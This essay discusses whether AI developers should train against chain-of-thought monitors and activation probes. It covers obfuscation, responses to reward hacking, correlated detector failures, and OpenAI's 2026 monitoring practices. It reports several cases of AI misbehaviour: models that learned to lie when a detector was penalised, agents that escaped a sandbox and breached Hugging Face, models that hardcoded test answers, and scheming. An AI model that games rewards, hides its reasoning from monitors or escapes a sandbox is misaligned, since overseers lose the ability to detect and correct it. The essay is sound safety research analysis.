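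But the harm isn't simply proportional to the pressure. Cundy and Gleave's policies switched from mostly honest to mostly lying within a narrow range of detector recall. Fel and colleagues' probe failed in a game that offered an easy alternative to cheating.

### A longer list of responses

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some proxies, and perhaps many. Its author considers current language models fairly well aligned in most contexts and notes that developers achieved this by training on proxies such as human and AI ratings. The essay recommends using detectors that differ in what they read and which model they run on, so that an easy way to evade one would trigger another, and reserving some for evaluation.

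It also lists responses to detected misbehaviour, most of which Rauno Arike compiled with reward hacks in mind:

| Response | What the developer does | Comment in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Environment repair | Fixes the flaw that allowed the hack | None |
| Self-filtering | Asks the model whether it misbehaved and drops the samples where it says yes | May work better with a prompt that induces a good persona |
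| External filtering | Drops the samples that a separate classifier flags | Will probably miss subtler hacks as models get smarter |
| Penalty | Lowers the reward of flagged samples | Likely to teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect |
| Offline filtering | Trains one model without countermeasures, then trains another on its filtered rollouts | Still produced hacking and misalignment in one study |
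| Persona steering | Steers away from the assistant persona where the environment may reward hacking | Should act like inoculation prompting |
| Recontextualisation | Samples responses with a prompt for good behaviour, then trains on them with a neutral prompt | None |
| Deliberative alignment | Trains the model to reason about written rules | Probably helpful on balance |
| Self-distillation | Has the model reflect on its hacks, gives these notes to a copy, and trains on the copy's new answer | None |

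The author suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality and extract principles that would also rule out better-hidden versions. Developers would then train on those principles, either by deliberative alignment or by having the model criticise and revise its own answers. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't directly contrast a flagged hack with an unflagged one. But the essay reports no experiment testing the procedure, and if the environment still rewards the hack, that reward would work against the training on principles, so developers would do better to repair the environment first.

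### Whether interpretability is worth protecting

Schoen and Nanda's disagreement is partly about how much developers would lose if training broke their interpretability tools. In February 2026, Nanda wrote that he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and that he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in system cards experimental, with nothing important depending on it. He thought chains of thought had been easier to defend because they were clearly useful. He said researchers had not yet shown an important use for model internals, apart from probes for misuse.

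His point is weaker now, because in August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring across all stages of training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the system includes activation classifiers that inspect every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, and adds about 20 per cent to the computation required for the activity it monitors.

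Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay tested the whole system, including models that read the agents' reasoning and actions, so we can't tell how much the activation probes contributed. But a major developer now relies on probes as its first layer of monitoring, and training that broke them would weaken that monitoring.

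Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even a good internal detector may not persuade anyone to act, but that detection has other uses. Developers could study ways to prevent misalignment by iterating, or even training, against their detectors, and more robust detectors would make this more useful. They would need models with deliberately planted misbehaviour to tell whether they had removed the misalignment or only the signal.

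### Spending one tool and keeping another

Nanda replies to Schoen that interpretability includes several techniques. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes, activation oracles or probes for other concepts might still work. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training against probes is better than training against chain-of-thought monitors, since developers can fit new probes. One commenter there accepts training on the chain of thought as long as other reliable methods remain, and thinks the real danger is losing all of them.

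These plans depend on how closely the detectors' failures are related. The essay points out that optimising against one detector may also weaken the others, or the detectors may share blind spots from the start. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 90 per cent of bad cases, and training against A leaves only the kinds of bad case that A misses. If their errors are independent, B still catches 90 per cent of those. If B misses half of what A misses, it catches 50 per cent, and if they miss the same cases, it catches none. B's average recall before training is 90 per cent in all three situations, so developers have to measure B's recall on the cases that A misses.

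That measurement doesn't cover deterioration during training. A more complete test would train several models with planted misbehaviour against one detection method, then measure how well the other methods find the remaining misbehaviour. Existing results are mixed. New linear probes have usually worked after training, but Wong and colleagues' text judges became less accurate together.

### Who has to prove what

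Schoen says that companies use a helpful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. His first example is that Anthropic originally trained on the chain of thought. His second is OpenAI, which published evidence that such training can cause obfuscation but still used deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on reasoning about safety rules, without showing that it avoids the problem. He fears that a company will adopt a probe-based remedy for reward hacking even if it has no other detector that it can trust afterwards.

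A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gave the example of OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning seemed to contain less odd, repetitive language in checkpoints from before safety training than in the final model. The commenter argued that obvious loss of legibility had not stopped OpenAI from using the technique, but didn't claim that the comparison proved what caused the odd language.

Nanda replies that other researchers could easily test for obfuscation even if Goodfire didn't, and that he would probably assign someone to do it. He also says critics would have to show either that the method fails at its job or that the tool it breaks is useful and important. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that developers can partly judge in advance whether a set-up favours obfuscation, and doubts that held-out tests are as essential here as elsewhere in machine learning. It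 notes that parents don't usually avoid teaching children good behaviour just to keep a fair test of their upbringing. It admits that the analogy is imperfect. Developers, unlike parents, also have to decide whether to release thousands of copies of what they have trained.

Schoen has the better argument for frontier models. Outside researchers can show that a method fails on a small open model, but only the company can test its own model, data and detectors. Wong and colleagues' results changed with the threshold, the difficulty of the problems and the random seed, so a reassuring result from a different setup is weak evidence about a particular frontier training run. This is not an argument against experiments on small models, which are most of what Nanda is asking for.

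### Reward hacking and scheming

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more supportive of training against reward hacking and careless work than against scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing cooperative. It says developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it. The distinction makes sense because developers can often confirm a reward hack without the detector, by running the code or reading the tests. A scheming model has a motive to appear reformed, so its good behaviour after training is much weaker evidence that the training worked.

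Some companies might deploy such a model anyway, so the essay cites *Catching AIs Red-Handed*, which suggests ways to learn from a single escape attempt. Developers could vary the inputs to produce similar attempts, check which safeguards detected the original, and test whether newly trained models still collude with it. Most of these suggestions use the attempt to study or test models instead of penalising them for it.

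In practice, the same tools often have to detect both problems. A commenter on the essay feared that companies would optimise the chain of thought for ordinary product reasons and then have no legible evidence if a model was scheming. Nanda has a similar concern about probes for reward hacking and probes for deception.

Leaving reward hacking uncorrected can also damage a deception probe. In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' environments, the model had to write a Python function and could see the test case that would score it. A penalty on length made hardcoding the answer the most rewarding strategy. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also endorsed hardcoding as acceptable in 45 to 65 per cent of responses, up from 10 to 40 per cent before training.

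This weakens the case for a simple ban, because a deception probe can stop working even if developers never train on it. It also strengthens the case for repairing the environment.

### What laboratories say they do

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend that automated graders, the models that score responses for the reward, should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning (its chain of thought), according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason for such a rule. Reasoning that training doesn't directly reward may reveal things that the outputs are rewarded for hiding, such as an intention to misbehave.

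The same guidelines accept training against bad behaviour. They recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and cleaning up training datasets with AI agents and manual review. They also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI's published approach is close to Schoen's because it penalises bad behaviour, repairs the data, and keeps the chain of thought for monitoring.

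Following such a rule has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that Sam Bowman of Anthropic has said the company's graders don't see the chain of thought, but that Anthropic has also accidentally trained on it more than once.

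OpenAI also measures whether monitoring still works. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour, and finds that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to reduce it meaningfully. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. These tests can reveal damage from accidents that the rule about graders failed to prevent.

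The press accounts of OpenAI's guidelines and monitoring system report no equivalent rule for activations. They describe the activation classifiers as monitors that trigger an investigation, and don't mention using their scores as a reward. But a rule about what graders may read doesn't obviously cover probes, because a probe's score could enter the reward without any grader seeing the reasoning. A company that wants to keep its probes as monitors would need to prohibit that use separately.

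Even without such a reward, the alarms can influence which models developers keep. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's teams should pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. If they then find and close a hole in the sandbox, they are repairing the environment, but if they restart from different checkpoints until the alarms stop, they are using the probe to select models.
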